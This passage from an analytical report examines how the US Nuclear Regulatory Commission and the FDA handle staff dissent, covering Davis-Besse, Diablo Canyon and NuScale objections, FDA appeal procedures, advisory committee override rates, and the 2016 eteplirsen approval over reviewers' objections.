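On 4 December 2001 the NRC accepted FirstEnergy's offer by letter and promised a written assessment. The assessment arrived a year later, after the hole was found and while the inspector general was investigating. An NRC manager called the delay an "oversight". Reasons written at that point are weak evidence of what persuaded people in November 2001, even if the people who wrote them were honest.

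The inspector general concluded that the NRC had made its decision "in large part" to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. He also found that the NRC seemed to want absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant. Collins had told investigators that he never meant to issue the order because he lacked a regulatory basis for it, although he had sent it to his superiors with a strong justification.

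The commissioners unanimously rejected most of this. They said that safety had come first, that the August request had always allowed plants to argue for a later date, and that the draft order was a precaution in case talks failed. According to Meserve, no senior official remembered Collins raising the doubts he described. The commissioners did accept that the staff should have written down their reasons earlier and made sure they understood FirstEnergy's promises.

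Some evidence supports the inspector general's view of the role money played. FirstEnergy's president had told Collins that an early shutdown would hurt the company, and Collins said it was proper to consider a plant's costs as long as safety was maintained. That doesn't show that cost drove the decision. GAO found nothing in the NRC's records to support or refute the inspector general's claim, and said it couldn't judge whether the decision itself had been reasonable. A good memo written at the time might have cleared the managers, so the missing records hurt them as well as their critics.

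The surviving records are awkward for the agency. Two days after the meeting, staff briefed the commissioners' aides using the NRC's own slides, which the anti-nuclear group NIRS reproduced in *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision*. According to the slides, the plan did not explicitly meet four of the five safety principles staff tested it against. GAO found no analysis of how FirstEnergy's promises improved matters, and one NRC official dismissed the measures as "window dressing". The worker assigned to the emergency water supply turned out to have other duties. Meserve said the agency had quickly cleared up that misunderstanding and that it had not affected the risk assessment.

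The NRC fined FirstEnergy more than $5 million, the largest fine in the agency's history, and the company paid another $28 million under a settlement, according to an NRC fact sheet. The agency let the plant restart in March 2004. It rejected GAO's recommendation to write specific guidance on when to shut a plant down, saying its existing guidance was enough.

### Diablo Canyon: an objection about the licence

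Michael Peck used the formal procedures that the three Davis-Besse dissenters had passed up. He had been the NRC's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a two-reactor plant that Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) runs on the California coast. In 2011 the company sent the NRC a new study of the local geology, prompted by the 2008 discovery of the Shoreline fault. In a *Differing Professional Opinion* submitted to the NRC, Peck pointed out that, by the company's own calculations, three nearby faults could shake the plant much harder than its "safe shutdown earthquake", the strongest shaking that a plant's designers must assume when they show that it can still shut down safely.

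The plant's original design assumed a peak ground acceleration of 0.4 g, or 40% of the acceleration due to gravity. During construction, geologists identified a larger fault offshore, the Hosgri, and PG&E checked the plant again at 0.75 g. The shaking from the newly studied faults fell between these two figures. NRC staff concluded that the plant could withstand it because engineers had already analyzed the design for stronger shaking.

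Peck answered that the two checks used different rules. The Hosgri check allowed more favourable assumptions, for instance about how much a structure damps vibration and how strong its materials are. A pipe support might therefore pass at 0.75 g under the Hosgri rules and fail at 0.6 g under the original ones. Peck held that the licence required the original rules for the new faults, so PG&E had to either show that the plant met those rules or get its licence amended.

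Common Dreams (2014), citing his 42-page filing, reported that he wanted the reactors shut down until the company had shown that their safety systems would work under the stronger shaking. In a summary published in the Santa Barbara Independent as *Diablo's Former Inspector Explains*, he noted no immediate or significant safety issue, so a reader could agree with him and still think Diablo Canyon was probably safe. His concern was that the plant was operating outside the limits in its licence, which reduces the margin meant to protect against surprises.

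The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Diablo Canyon* supported Peck on both points, arguing that PG&E had not fully evaluated whether an earthquake on the Shoreline fault could damage vital equipment, and that the utility's related evaluations had used methods the NRC did not accept. The group is a long-standing critic of the agency, but its second point concerns the part of Peck's case that is hardest to answer, because a check under lenient rules can't by itself prove that a plant meets strict ones.

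The NRC could reply that Peck had misread the licence, and that its approval of the Hosgri check made those rules part of the plant's requirements. Whether that reply is right depends on which documents make up the plant's licensing basis. According to a paper in the NRC's files, these are the regulations, the company's written commitments and the design basis, so remarks in the agency's own safety evaluations don't change the licence. If the paper is right, Peck's position is stronger, because the NRC's case depended heavily on how its staff had treated the Hosgri fault decades earlier.

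Peck first filed a non-concurrence. When that failed to change the agency's position, he filed a DPO on 19 July 2013. Pedersen, who managed the dissent programme, recorded in *Differing Professional Opinion Involving Diablo Canyon Seismic Issues* that she accepted it for review on 31 July. The plant kept running throughout the process.

The review panel ruled against Peck, New Times reported. It accepted the staff's view that the earlier Hosgri work covered the shaking from the Shoreline fault, so the new geology didn't put the plant outside its licence. The NRC had also told every US plant to reassess its earthquake risk after the 2011 Fukushima accident, and it preferred to handle new findings through that programme. This was a reasonable way to study the hazard but a less complete answer to Peck, who was asking whether the plant met its existing licence in the meantime.

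He appealed to the executive director for operations, again arguing that the plant was operating outside its licence, and lost in September 2014. The panel, decision and appeal took about 14 months in all. Outsiders can examine his reasoning alongside the agency's in the file, which they can't do for the three Davis-Besse votes. But no inspection could settle his case as one had at Davis-Besse, because the two sides disagreed mostly about which rules applied.

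Peck had asked the NRC to make his objection public, according to Friends of the Earth's *Diablo Canyon secret document details federal safety alarm* (2014). The agency had not done so when the Associated Press reported on it in August 2014, 13 months after he filed. New Times' *Solid Ground* reported that the NRC released its response on 10 September, within an hour of a company study that also found the plant safe. For about two weeks, the public could read the dissent but not the NRC's response. The agency might have done better to publish both together as soon as the appeal ended.

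### NuScale: a design change and a dissent about whether it was enough

NuScale's small reactor cools itself in an emergency without pumps. Water boils in the core, the steam condenses on cooler metal, and the water runs back. The water contains boron, which absorbs neutrons and limits the chain reaction. When the water boils, most of the boron stays behind, so the condensed water contains very little. That water can collect in the downcomer, the ring-shaped space through which water returns to the core. If it entered the core quickly, it could restart the chain reaction in a reactor that the operators believed they had shut down.

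NRC staff had raised a version of this problem earlier in the review, in a formal question in the NRC's files that asked NuScale to analyse how a worst-case dilution would affect the core. But the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards seems to have made NuScale act. After the committee drew attention to dilution in the downcomer at its meetings, NuScale wrote an internal report about the problem on 27 February 2020 and then changed its emergency cooling design.

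In July 2020, after that change, Shanlai Lu, an engineer in the NRC's reactor regulation office, wrote a technical report to support a staff non-concurrence over the agency's approval of the new design. *Evaluation of NuScale Post ECCS Actuation Boron Dilution Events* (Lu, 2020) argued that the company's changes left part of the problem unsolved. It attributed those changes to the committee's comments, so Lu's dissent did not cause them.

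According to the non-concurrence, NuScale had failed to evaluate some of the ways dilution could happen. One was using the plant's water-treatment system after emergency cooling had started, which could send water into the vessel and disturb the layers. Another was water sloshing slowly back and forth at low pressure. In its account, the gaps arose because NuScale was late to recognize boron dilution in its ranking of the most important physical effects.

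In the NRC's reply, an official answered these points one by one. The official agreed that NuScale had found deficiencies in how it carried out recommendations from that ranking and had listed them among the apparent causes of the problem. This was more useful than a flat denial because it separated a fault in the company's process from the question of whether the finished design was safe. The agency removed commercially sensitive passages from the published version, so an outside engineer can follow only part of the argument.

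The advisory committee took a position between Lu's and the agency's. At a July 2020 meeting, one member said the changes "certainly address" dilution during one form of cooling, but that the concern was now elsewhere, according to an NRC transcript. The committee concluded later that month that NuScale's reactor could operate without undue risk. It also listed work still to be done, including on a way to recover from boron dilution without causing a surge in the reaction, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC nears completion of NuScale SMR design review*. Margaret Doane, then the NRC's executive director for operations, replied that the staff "acknowledges" the committee's request to review that work.

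The NRC based its *Transient and Accident Analyses* on the final revision of NuScale's application, dated 29 July, three weeks after Lu's report. The committee was already discussing the design changes, and Lu himself had connected them to its comments. It is therefore safer to credit the committee with the redesign, and Lu with documenting what he thought it had missed, than to infer from the timing that his objection led to a late fix.

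The NRC approved the design in September 2020. In October, the member who had led the committee's work on accident analysis still recommended evaluating how much boron dilution might add to the reactor's risk (March-Leuba, 2020, *Boron Dilution Events in the NuScale Power Module*). NuScale told Greentech Media that it would resolve the open design issues separately from its first customer's licence application (*NuScale Faces Questions on Nuclear Reactor Safety and Financing Its First Project*). Deferring a problem like this can be sensible when nobody is about to load fuel, but someone then has to remember the objection years later, when a plant needs a licence.

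Shortly after the approval, another engineer, John Ma, filed a DPO questioning whether the same reactor's building was strong enough to survive an earthquake. The NRC released the documents in April 2022, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC Must Act* (2022) took up his case. NuScale and its first customer, a group of utilities in the western US, cancelled their project in 2023, so neither Lu's objection nor Ma's has been tested in a working plant.

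## The FDA's rules on internal disputes and its record with advisory committees

Three NRC employees voted against their managers over Davis-Besse, and the agency could not later produce a list of who had attended the meeting. An FDA reviewer's disagreement is more likely to be documented, because each discipline writes its own review of a drug and those reviews go into a permanent record.

### The administrative file

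A federal regulation, 21 CFR 10.70 (reproduced by FindLaw), sets out what belongs in the administrative file for every significant FDA decision. The employees who handle a matter must keep its file complete. The file must include the evidence and reviews behind the decision and the recommendations of individual employees and their supervisors. Those recommendations must "reveal significant controversies or differences of opinion and their resolution".

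Anyone at the FDA who works or has worked on a matter may also write a personal memo for the file. This is easier than filing a non-concurrence at the NRC, where an employee who had no part in a document needs a manager's agreement to object. The memo's author must sign and date it, keep to the issues, and leave out personnel complaints. Once it is signed, nobody may alter or remove it, including the author, who must make any correction in a new document.

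Memos that employees write but leave out of the file "have no status or effect". A companion regulation, 21 CFR 10.75, requires anyone reviewing a decision inside the agency to rely on the file (FindLaw has the text), so a reviewer who argues only in meetings may have little to support an appeal. The FDA has also taken the position that supervisors, including the commissioner, can choose whether to take up a request for review.

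### Alignment without agreement

The FDA's drug centre adds its own procedures in a policy numbered MAPP 4151.8. The latest version, FDA's *Equal Voice* (2025), took effect on 12 August 2025. The only reason its change log lists for the revision is compliance with Executive Order 14151, President Trump's order ending federal diversity programmes, so the revision was probably not aimed at scientific disputes.

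For each decision, the centre designates a decision-maker, who hears from every relevant discipline and then shares the planned decision with the staff. The aim is "alignment", which the policy distinguishes from agreement. People align when they support a decision, even one they recommended against, because they know the decision-maker considered every view and that the decision is evidence-based and in patients' interests.

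This works well for disagreements about judgement, such as how strongly to word a warning, but less well when the dissenter thinks the evidence is missing. A statistician who believes a trial failed can accept that the decision-maker listened, but can hardly affirm that the approval is evidence-based. An outsider who reads that a team "aligned" also can't tell how many members agreed.

When staff can't agree, the FDA's policy forbids pressuring them to change their views. A decision-maker who disagrees with a discipline must explain why, early enough for that discipline to escalate the dispute. The decision-maker then writes a memo for the file covering the main issues, the reasoning and how any dissent was handled.

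Representatives speak for each discipline and check with their managers that they are presenting its position. A lone reviewer may therefore lose the argument inside the statistics office before the decision-maker hears it. The reviewer can still appeal within the office or write a personal memo, but the decision-maker may see only one statistical position at the meeting.

### Three ways to appeal inside the drug centre

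An employee starts a formal appeal by writing a dispute statement, which sets out the disputed position, the changes the employee wants and the reasons. The statement goes to managers and into the administrative file, and no one may change or remove it.

The statement can't rely on new information, and the FDA counts a new analysis of old data as new. If a manager dismisses a statistician's concern and the statistician reruns the numbers in response, the statistician must take the new result back to the original decision-maker before using it in an appeal. This gives the decision-maker a fair chance to respond, but it can use up time when a decision is due within weeks.

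Procedure A is for disputes within one chain of command. The official one level above the decision-maker reviews the dispute, decides it and writes a memo. A dissenter who still can't accept the decision can take the dispute up another level, and so on up to the centre's director.

Procedure B covers disputes between chains of command, such as one between the statisticians and the neurology office. The official above the decision-maker still decides, but should first ask managers at the same level in the other disciplines for their views. That official belongs to the decision-maker's chain of command, at least until the case reaches someone who supervises both sides. Neither procedure sets deadlines for these decisions.

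Procedure C takes a dissent straight to the director. The policy reserves it for cases in which the dissenter expects significant harm to the agency's public health mission and the other routes would probably be too slow. The dissenter sends a written package to the centre's ombudsman, who handles disputes and screens the request in consultation with the director. If they accept it, the director appoints someone to chair a panel of usually two or three members. If the dissenter supplied a list of possible members, one comes from that list. The panel should exclude people who have already decided the matter.

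| Step in Procedure C | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Ombudsman accepts or refuses the case | 5 business days after receiving it |
| Director appoints the chair | 2 business days after acceptance |
| Chair appoints the members | 5 business days after acceptance |
| Panel makes its recommendation | 35 business days after receiving the package |
| Director decides and writes a memo | 5 business days after the recommendation |

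A case that used all of this time would take about 50 business days, although the director can shorten the panel's review and may need longer to clear an outside expert for conflicts of interest. The NRC's old goal for a DPO was 135 business days, and its new one is 11 to 21. If the ombudsman refuses the case, the dissenter can appeal the refusal within ten calendar days or use Procedure A or B instead.

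Staff can't use Procedure C once the director has decided the matter, even if the director overruled the reviewers, as happened with the muscular dystrophy drug eteplirsen in 2016.

Whoever decides an appeal under any of the three procedures should also sign the underlying decision, so that an official who overrules a dissenter can't leave a subordinate to sign the approval or refusal. The rule applies only to formal appeals, so a senior official can still shape a decision informally and let someone else sign it, as Cavazzoni did with aducanumab.

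### The appeal to the commissioner

If a centre's director rules against a dissenter, the dissenter has ten days to appeal to the agency. *Scientific Dispute Resolution at FDA* (FDA, 2009), staff guide SMG 9010.1, last amended in May 2021, sets out the procedure. A board led by the agency's chief scientist examines the case. Its members include the ombudsmen of the FDA's centres, and anyone from the centre involved in the dispute must recuse themselves.

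The board asks whether the centre followed its own procedures, whether it considered all the relevant evidence, and whether the dissenter had a chance to be heard at each level up to the director. If the answer to all three is yes, the centre's decision stands. Otherwise the commissioner can send the case back to the same director for correction. The board should finish within 60 calendar days, and the commissioner should rule within 90.

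The guide's detailed instructions limit the commissioner's ruling to how the centre handled the case, although one sentence suggests that the commissioner settles "the issue under dispute". A dissenter can therefore win by showing that the director ignored an analysis, but probably not by showing that a director who considered the analysis and documented the decision drew the wrong conclusion.

There is still a good argument for the limit, because commissioners are political appointees who may know little about the disease in question, and letting them re-decide the science would let politics influence individual drug decisions. This matters more now that the FDA has no permanent commissioner. Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*, reported on 1 December that some analysts expected the agency to lack a full-time chief for the rest of Trump's term.

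### Work continues during a dispute

Under the same guide, staff keep working on an application during an appeal, and the FDA can issue its final decision before the appeal is resolved. The centre's director can pause the decision only if the appeal raises substantial questions about a significant risk to public health and waiting would not itself harm public health. The FDA (2014) wrote the same two conditions into its procedure for disputes between centres.

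The second condition is hard to meet for the drugs that cause the fiercest disputes. If patients are dying and have no other treatment, a director who believes the drug works will also believe that a delay would lead to deaths, while the dissenter, who thinks it doesn't work, will see no harm in waiting. The director has to take a side in the dispute to apply the test, and may be the person the dissenter is appealing against.

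The FDA has a reason to keep working on an approval during a dispute, because a dissenter with a weak case could otherwise delay a useful drug for months. But an agency appeal can last 90 days, so the drug may reach patients before the dissenter gets an answer. An NRC employee who files a non-concurrence is in a better position, because filing one usually pauses the decision.

### What the FDA has to publish

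Section 505(l) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires the FDA to publish much of this material after an approval. According to the text on govinfo, the FDA must publish an "action package" within 30 days of approving a drug whose active ingredient it has never approved before. For other drugs, it must publish one only after three people have requested it under freedom-of-information law.

The package includes a summary review with the conclusions of every discipline. The summary must note disagreements within the review team, explain how the agency resolved them and give the reasons for any non-concurrence. A division or office director who disagrees with the summary must write a separate review. The FDA must post the summary within 48 hours of approval unless it needs to remove confidential material.

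Under the same section, a scientific review belongs to the reviewer and "shall not be altered by management or the reviewer once final". This prevents a manager from softening an awkward review after the decision, or the reviewer from improving it with hindsight. It doesn't prevent a manager from pressuring the reviewer to change a draft.

These publication duties apply to approvals. If the FDA refuses a drug that its reviewers wanted to approve, section 505(l) doesn't require it to publish an action package. Outsiders can request the safety and effectiveness data in some cases, such as after a company gives up on approval. Overrides that block a drug are therefore harder to study than those that approve one.

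*Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration* (MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) covers all 174 published packages for new drugs approved from 2011 to 2015, and reports at least one recorded internal disagreement in 42 of them (24%). Most concerned details such as warnings or follow-up studies. In 12 packages (7%), FDA staff disagreed about whether to approve the drug at all. The FDA attached a risk-management programme or a requirement for further study to 11 of those 12 approvals.

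The FDA records far more dissent than the NRC, where formal dissents are rare. Much of the difference probably arises because FDA reviewers record disagreements as part of their job, while an NRC engineer has to start a special procedure and become known as the person who filed a dissent.

MacGregor and colleagues may have undercounted disagreements, since they could find only written ones and could not study refused drugs. They also questioned whether disagreements would stay visible after the FDA began to replace separate reviews from each discipline with a single integrated one. Section 505(l) still requires the agency to report disagreements, but a paragraph summarising a dispute is much less useful to an outside statistician than the dissenter's own analysis.

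### How often the FDA departs from committee votes

Two other parts of the same Act cover outside advisers. Before approving a drug with a new active ingredient, the FDA must refer the drug to an advisory committee or explain in its action letter why it did not. After a committee advises the FDA, the responsible official has 90 days to announce a decision or explain why there isn't one yet, and must document the reasons for the final decision.

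*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) covers 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015 at which committees voted. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reported that 271 of these concerned new products, 78 new uses and 27 safety measures. The FDA departed from the committee's advice 22% of the time (roughly 83 cases), and in three quarters of those it was more restrictive than the committee.

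The FDA departed from its committees' advice more often when the committee was divided. Media coverage, public speakers and members' conflicts of interest had no detectable association with these departures. The FDA was also less likely to adopt new safety measures than its committees were to recommend them, so its record doesn't look like simple caution. It was slower than its advisers to make changes, whether they loosened or tightened regulation.

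Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, seemed to find the opposite. They examined 409 meetings on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021 and could compare 298 votes with the FDA's actions. By November 2022 the agency had followed 262 of those votes, or 88%. It was more permissive than the committee in 26 of the 36 departures and stricter in 10.

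Timing explains most of the conflict. Zhang and colleagues followed each case for a year, while Daval and colleagues also checked what had happened by November 2022, up to 12 years after some of the votes. Their figures for new drugs show how much that matters:

| Committee's vote on a new drug | Approved within a year | Approved by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 | 142 of 147 |
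| Against approval | 8 of 66 | 20 of 60 |

(The last column leaves out eight votes that a committee later revisited.)

After one year, the FDA had held back 22 drugs that committees supported and approved 8 that they opposed. So 73% of its departures from committee votes were restrictive, almost the same as the 75% in the earlier study. The balance shifted later because the agency went on approving drugs from both groups. When it approved a drug after a negative vote, the median wait was 700 days, which is long enough for a company to produce new evidence, and an approval based on evidence the committee never saw isn't really an override.

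The one-year figures are therefore the better guide to overrides, though they aren't perfect. Many of the 22 drugs that committees backed and the FDA didn't approve within a year were only delayed, and the FDA may have approved some of the 8 that committees opposed because of new data. The FDA also leaned less toward restriction than these counts suggest, going against 15% of the votes for approval and 12% of the votes against it. The first group is larger mainly because committees voted yes more than twice as often as no.

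When a committee opposed a new drug, the FDA approved it within a year about one time in eight. Aducanumab was one of these exceptions. The FDA approved it seven months after the panel's vote.

Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, found a similar rate of agreement. Within a year, the FDA had followed the committee in 75 of 88 cases (85%), and three of the other 13 were tied votes. Half of the voting members were temporary members who had joined for a particular meeting.

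High agreement doesn't show that committees change the FDA's decisions. The committees and the FDA both usually favour approval, so if they had decided independently at the rates in the table, they would have agreed on about 55% of new drugs within a year. The actual agreement of 86% is well above that, but Daval and colleagues offered several explanations. The committees may persuade the FDA, they may predict what it would have done anyway, or the FDA may organise meetings to get the answer it wants.

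A yes-or-no vote can also hide what a committee advised. *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members* examined the explanations cancer experts gave after voting, because the votes alone may not capture their uncertainty. For the cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib, members voted to delay approval until trial results arrived, but the FDA approved both without waiting. Those members had asked for more evidence, which is a milder objection than saying the drugs don't work.

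### Fewer meetings, and what changed in 2025 and 2026

The FDA has consulted advisory committees less and less. Daval and colleagues counted 50 drug meetings in 2012 and 18 in each of 2020 and 2021. They also cited an earlier finding that the share of new drugs going to a committee before approval fell from more than half in 2010 to 6% in 2021. A high rate of agreement means less when the agency chooses which few drugs to ask about, because committees can't dissent on the drugs they never review.

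In 2025 George Tidmarsh, then director of the FDA's drug centre, said the agency wanted to move away from panels that vote on individual drugs. The FDA still held several prominent votes in the summer of 2026, three of them on products it had earlier turned away. In June a committee unanimously backed a Moderna flu vaccine that the agency had declined to review earlier that year (Alvarado (2026), *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*). In July another committee supported a Replimune melanoma treatment that the FDA had rejected twice, although agency scientists still had concerns (Gardner (2026), *Replimune melanoma drug wins support of FDA panel*).

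Asking a committee for a second opinion after a refusal differs from the practice Daval and colleagues described, in which the FDA rarely went back to its advisers before approving a drug they had opposed. A second opinion can correct a mistake by the agency's reviewers. It can also give officials who want to approve a product some support against those reviewers, and the vote alone doesn't show which has happened.

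The committees voted against some products and backed others. *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel* (Fidler, 2026) reported that experts found no proof of benefit in the third product the FDA had turned away, a treatment for heart disease caused by Duchenne muscular dystrophy. A week earlier, another panel had narrowly backed wider use of four peptides despite little evidence that they were safe or worked (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*). The vote on two of them was 8 to 6 with one abstention, according to RAPS's *FDA advisory committee backs two controversial peptides*.

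These four meetings are weak evidence that the FDA's drug centre has gone back to asking outsiders about its hardest approvals, because none of them was about an ordinary new drug application. The FDA's biologics centre handles the vaccine, the cell therapy and the melanoma treatment, which uses a modified virus. The peptide vote was about what pharmacies may mix for their customers.

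## Eteplirsen, 2016: a centre director overrules her reviewers

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is a genetic disease that affects about 1 in 3,600 boys. Their muscle cells make little or no dystrophin, a protein that protects the cells from the strain of contracting. Fat and scar tissue gradually replace the muscle, and patients usually die of heart or breathing failure between their teens and thirties. In 2016 doctors could slow the decline with steroids but had no approved drug for the disease itself.

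Cells build the protein dystrophin from a genetic message made up of segments called exons. In Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a mutation disrupts the message, so the cell can't make a usable protein. Sarepta Therapeutics designed eteplirsen for the roughly 13% of patients whose mutations it might work around. The drug makes the cell skip exon 51, so it can read the rest of the message and produce a shortened dystrophin. People with Becker muscular dystrophy, a milder disease, have a similar short protein.

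### Twelve boys and a tiny increase

Sarepta's main trial enrolled 12 boys. For 24 weeks, eight received eteplirsen and four a placebo, and then all 12 received the drug. The treated boys did no better on the main physical test, the distance they could walk in six minutes. Sarepta and its researchers still announced a great success, partly by leaving out two treated boys who had soon lost the ability to walk. They also reported large increases in dystrophin, but most of the increase disappeared when three pathologists reread the images without knowing who had received what.

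The FDA urged Sarepta to run a larger placebo trial. The company replied that it was short of the drug and that families wouldn't risk getting a placebo, after publicity had convinced many of them that the drug worked. Instead, it compared the 12 boys on the drug with 13 untreated boys from Italian and Belgian registries. The treated boys seemed to keep walking longer, but walking tests depend on effort, and families who seek out a trial may differ from those who don't.

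On 25 April 2016 the FDA asked its advisory committee on nervous-system drugs about both routes to approval. Accelerated approval depended on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement used in place of a direct benefit to patients, which in this case was dystrophin. Six members voted that good studies had shown that eteplirsen raised dystrophin to a level reasonably likely to predict a benefit, and seven voted that they had not. Ordinary approval required clinical results showing that the drug worked. Three members voted that the results showed this, seven voted that they did not, and three abstained. RAPS (2016) reported that several physicians on the panel objected to the trial's controls.

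More than 50 people spoke at the meeting, including most of the boys in the trial. The boys and their families described remarkable improvements, but all the boys had declined in formal tests. Two members who voted against accelerated approval said the testimony suggested the drug worked, and three of the six votes in favour came from patient and consumer representatives. The close vote was therefore weak support for either side.

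The FDA then asked for muscle samples from another Sarepta study. In 12 boys treated for 48 weeks, dystrophin rose by an average of about 0.3% of the normal level, and only one boy gained more than 1%. FDA staff had watched the laboratory work, and everyone at the agency accepted that the increase was real. They disagreed about whether such a small increase could help anyone.

### Woodcock's case for flexibility

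Janet Woodcock, the director of the FDA's drug centre, signed a decision memo in favour of accelerated approval on 14 July. She argued that nobody knew the minimum amount of dystrophin a patient needed, and that another six months or a year of walking would be a real benefit. Many experts thought patients needed at least 10% of the normal level. Woodcock believed this figure came from older staining tests, which gave readings about ten percentage points higher than the more precise test Sarepta now used. If so, differences well below 10% could matter.

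Her best evidence came from boys with a different mutation, whose cells seem to make traces of dystrophin naturally. They keep walking about two years longer than other boys with Duchenne. In Sarepta's 12-boy trial, the boys with more dystrophin had also declined less on a broad test of movement.

Woodcock had told the committee that the FDA works hard to avoid approving useless drugs but gives little thought to the harm of rejecting one that works. In a fatal disease, patients bear most of that harm. She argued that accelerated approval exists to accept more uncertainty, and that it requires a later trial because the agency will sometimes be wrong. In a letter to her published by UCLA (2016), Duchenne researchers outside the agency agreed that the evidence supported accelerated approval, although they cited the data released for the April meeting and not the disappointing new samples.

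### Unger's case against approval

Ellis Unger ran the office above the neurology division and would normally have made the decision. The division's reviewers unanimously recommended refusal, and the statisticians, the clinical pharmacologists and Unger's boss, John Jenkins, agreed. Woodcock therefore overruled a far more united staff than the one that later split over aducanumab.

In *Agency Scientific Dispute*, Unger (2016) concluded that Woodcock had no reliable way to connect a 0.3% increase in dystrophin with slower decline. He compared the increase to clearing 1/32 of an inch from a sidewalk under ten inches of snow. Dystrophin physically supports muscle cells, so a trace of it is less likely to help than a trace of an enzyme, which can drive the same reaction repeatedly. Sarepta's interim chief executive had also warned the committee against comparing the company's measurements with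 published ones.

Unger accepted that some patients might benefit, but the law required more than a possibility. He asked whether any statistically significant increase in dystrophin would be too small if 0.3% was enough. Some boys make traces of dystrophin naturally, but his general point was that gaining 0.3% from a drug should help less than being born with it.

Unger also proposed randomly assigning boys to the existing dose or a much higher one, because eteplirsen had caused much more exon skipping in monkeys at higher doses. Other patients could get the drug before approval through a special access programme, with Sarepta recovering its costs. The plan would have addressed much of Woodcock's concern about leaving patients with nothing and tested a dose more likely to work.

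Woodcock doubted that Sarepta could afford to continue without an approval. She told the board that heard Unger's appeal that the company "needed to be capitalized", and noted that its share price had risen after an encouraging FDA letter. Her decision memo does not mention Sarepta's finances. The FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf, later accepted her assurance that science had determined the decision, according to Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approval After Eteplirsen*. Even so, a decision memo should mention a consideration like this, if only to explain why it did not affect the decision.

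### The appeal

Unger appealed to the commissioner's office on 18 July. He and Woodcock had agreed to skip the drug centre's own panel, which would have reported to Woodcock. The agency's review board, led by acting chief scientist Luciana Borio, could examine only how the centre had handled the dispute.

Woodcock told the board that she had leaned towards approval since 2014 and wanted to persuade the reviewers to be more flexible. On 4 May, before she had seen even drafts of their final reviews, she told the reviewers that she had reached a different conclusion. She wrote in her own memo that she had read Unger's, but this was apparently a draft, because he finalised his memo two days after she signed hers.

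The reviewers had about two days to comment on Woodcock's draft memo. Most of those who replied offered only factual corrections, because they thought she had made up her mind. One reviewer who knew the research on dystrophin well told the board that the memo contained new arguments, but had seen no point in responding to them. She therefore did not get expert criticism of the most disputed part of her reasoning.

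In *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen*, Borio (2016) reported that Unger had been able to present his views and that Woodcock had considered the relevant evidence. The board therefore didn't recommend sending the case back to her. But it found that she had "upended the typical review and decision-making process" and might have discouraged scientific debate. The board also found that Unger was heard partly because he persevered, which a junior reviewer might not have been able to do.

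The board also pointed out that nobody except Woodcock had formally reviewed the science behind Unger's objection. It urged Califf to do so himself or to convene a panel of experts. Borio added her personal view that the data did not support accelerated approval.

Califf deferred to Woodcock, and the FDA approved eteplirsen on 19 September. In his written decision, he found that she had not departed from her responsibilities or given in to outside pressure, BioPharma Dive reported. He later said he "didn't think a political appointee should be delving into individual product decisions", according to BioCentury's *Califf gives rationale for deferring Sarepta decision* (2016).

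But Unger and the reviewers weren't political appointees, and Califf could have asked independent scientists to examine the dispute instead of deferring to one of the two people in it.

Five days before the approval, Unger wrote to Califf that the decision was "simply a judgment call by Dr. Woodcock", according to BioSpace's *This Is Why Woodcock OKed Sarepta’s DMD Drug*. Woodcock had also described it to the board as her "medical/scientific judgment". Unger and Woodcock disagreed about whether judgement could make up for such a large gap in the evidence.

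Califf did agree with the reviewers about Sarepta's early claims. In the same decision, he called for the 2013 paper that reported them to be corrected or retracted, according to Retraction Watch's *Amid controversial Sarepta approval decision, FDA head calls for key study retraction*. Discover's *Eteplirsen* reports that he and Unger then wrote to the journal together.

### What later trials found

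Unger had warned that the approval would lower the standard for other drugs, and the next case partly supported his warning. The FDA first refused to approve golodirsen, a related Sarepta drug that skips exon 53. Unger objected to relying on dystrophin again and worried about infections and kidney damage. Peter Stein, the new head of the office for new drugs, granted Sarepta's appeal but criticised the company for being late with eteplirsen's confirmatory trial (the dispute is covered in Citeline's *With Sarepta’s Vyondys, US FDA Staff Saw Opportunity To Right Perceived Wrongs*). The FDA approved golodirsen in 2019 and casimersen, which skips exon 45, in 2021.

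Sarepta tested both of the newer drugs against a placebo in a nine-year trial called ESSENCE. *Two of Sarepta's DMD drugs fail to meet primary endpoint* (Beaney, 2025) reported that after 96 weeks, treated patients were faster by only 0.05 steps per second, which was not statistically significant. Sarepta blamed disruption from COVID-19. Excluding the affected data raised the difference to 0.11, which Clinical Trials Arena reported was still not significant. BriefGlance's *Sarepta Seeks Traditional FDA Approval for DMD Therapies Amid Conflicting Trial Data* reported that an updated company analysis put the difference at 0.12, right at the usual threshold for significance. The updated result is weaker evidence than a success on the planned analysis would have been.

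ESSENCE matters to the dispute, although it did not test eteplirsen, because Woodcock wrote in 2016 that a planned randomised trial of a related drug could show how well dystrophin predicts a benefit. The main result gave her theory little support, but it doesn't rule out a small benefit, which a trial of a slowly progressing disease can easily miss.

Other evidence is more favourable to eteplirsen but less reliable. *Impact of Eteplirsen Treatment Initiation Delays on Loss of Ambulation Incidence* (2026) uses a model based on studies of patients in ordinary care. It estimates that, for one group, immediate treatment would cut the share who lose the ability to walk within five years from 99.4% to 69.4%. Such a model can't fully correct for differences between treated and untreated patients. The reviewers raised the same objection to Sarepta's registry comparison.

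Unger was right that a drug of this type could produce far more dystrophin. Clinical Trials Arena reported that the higher dose of vesleteplirsen, Sarepta's successor to eteplirsen, raised patients' dystrophin to an average of 5.17% of normal, an increase 12.2 times as large as eteplirsen's. This supports Unger's argument for looking beyond the approved dose, but it doesn't show that patients with 5% of normal dystrophin do better.

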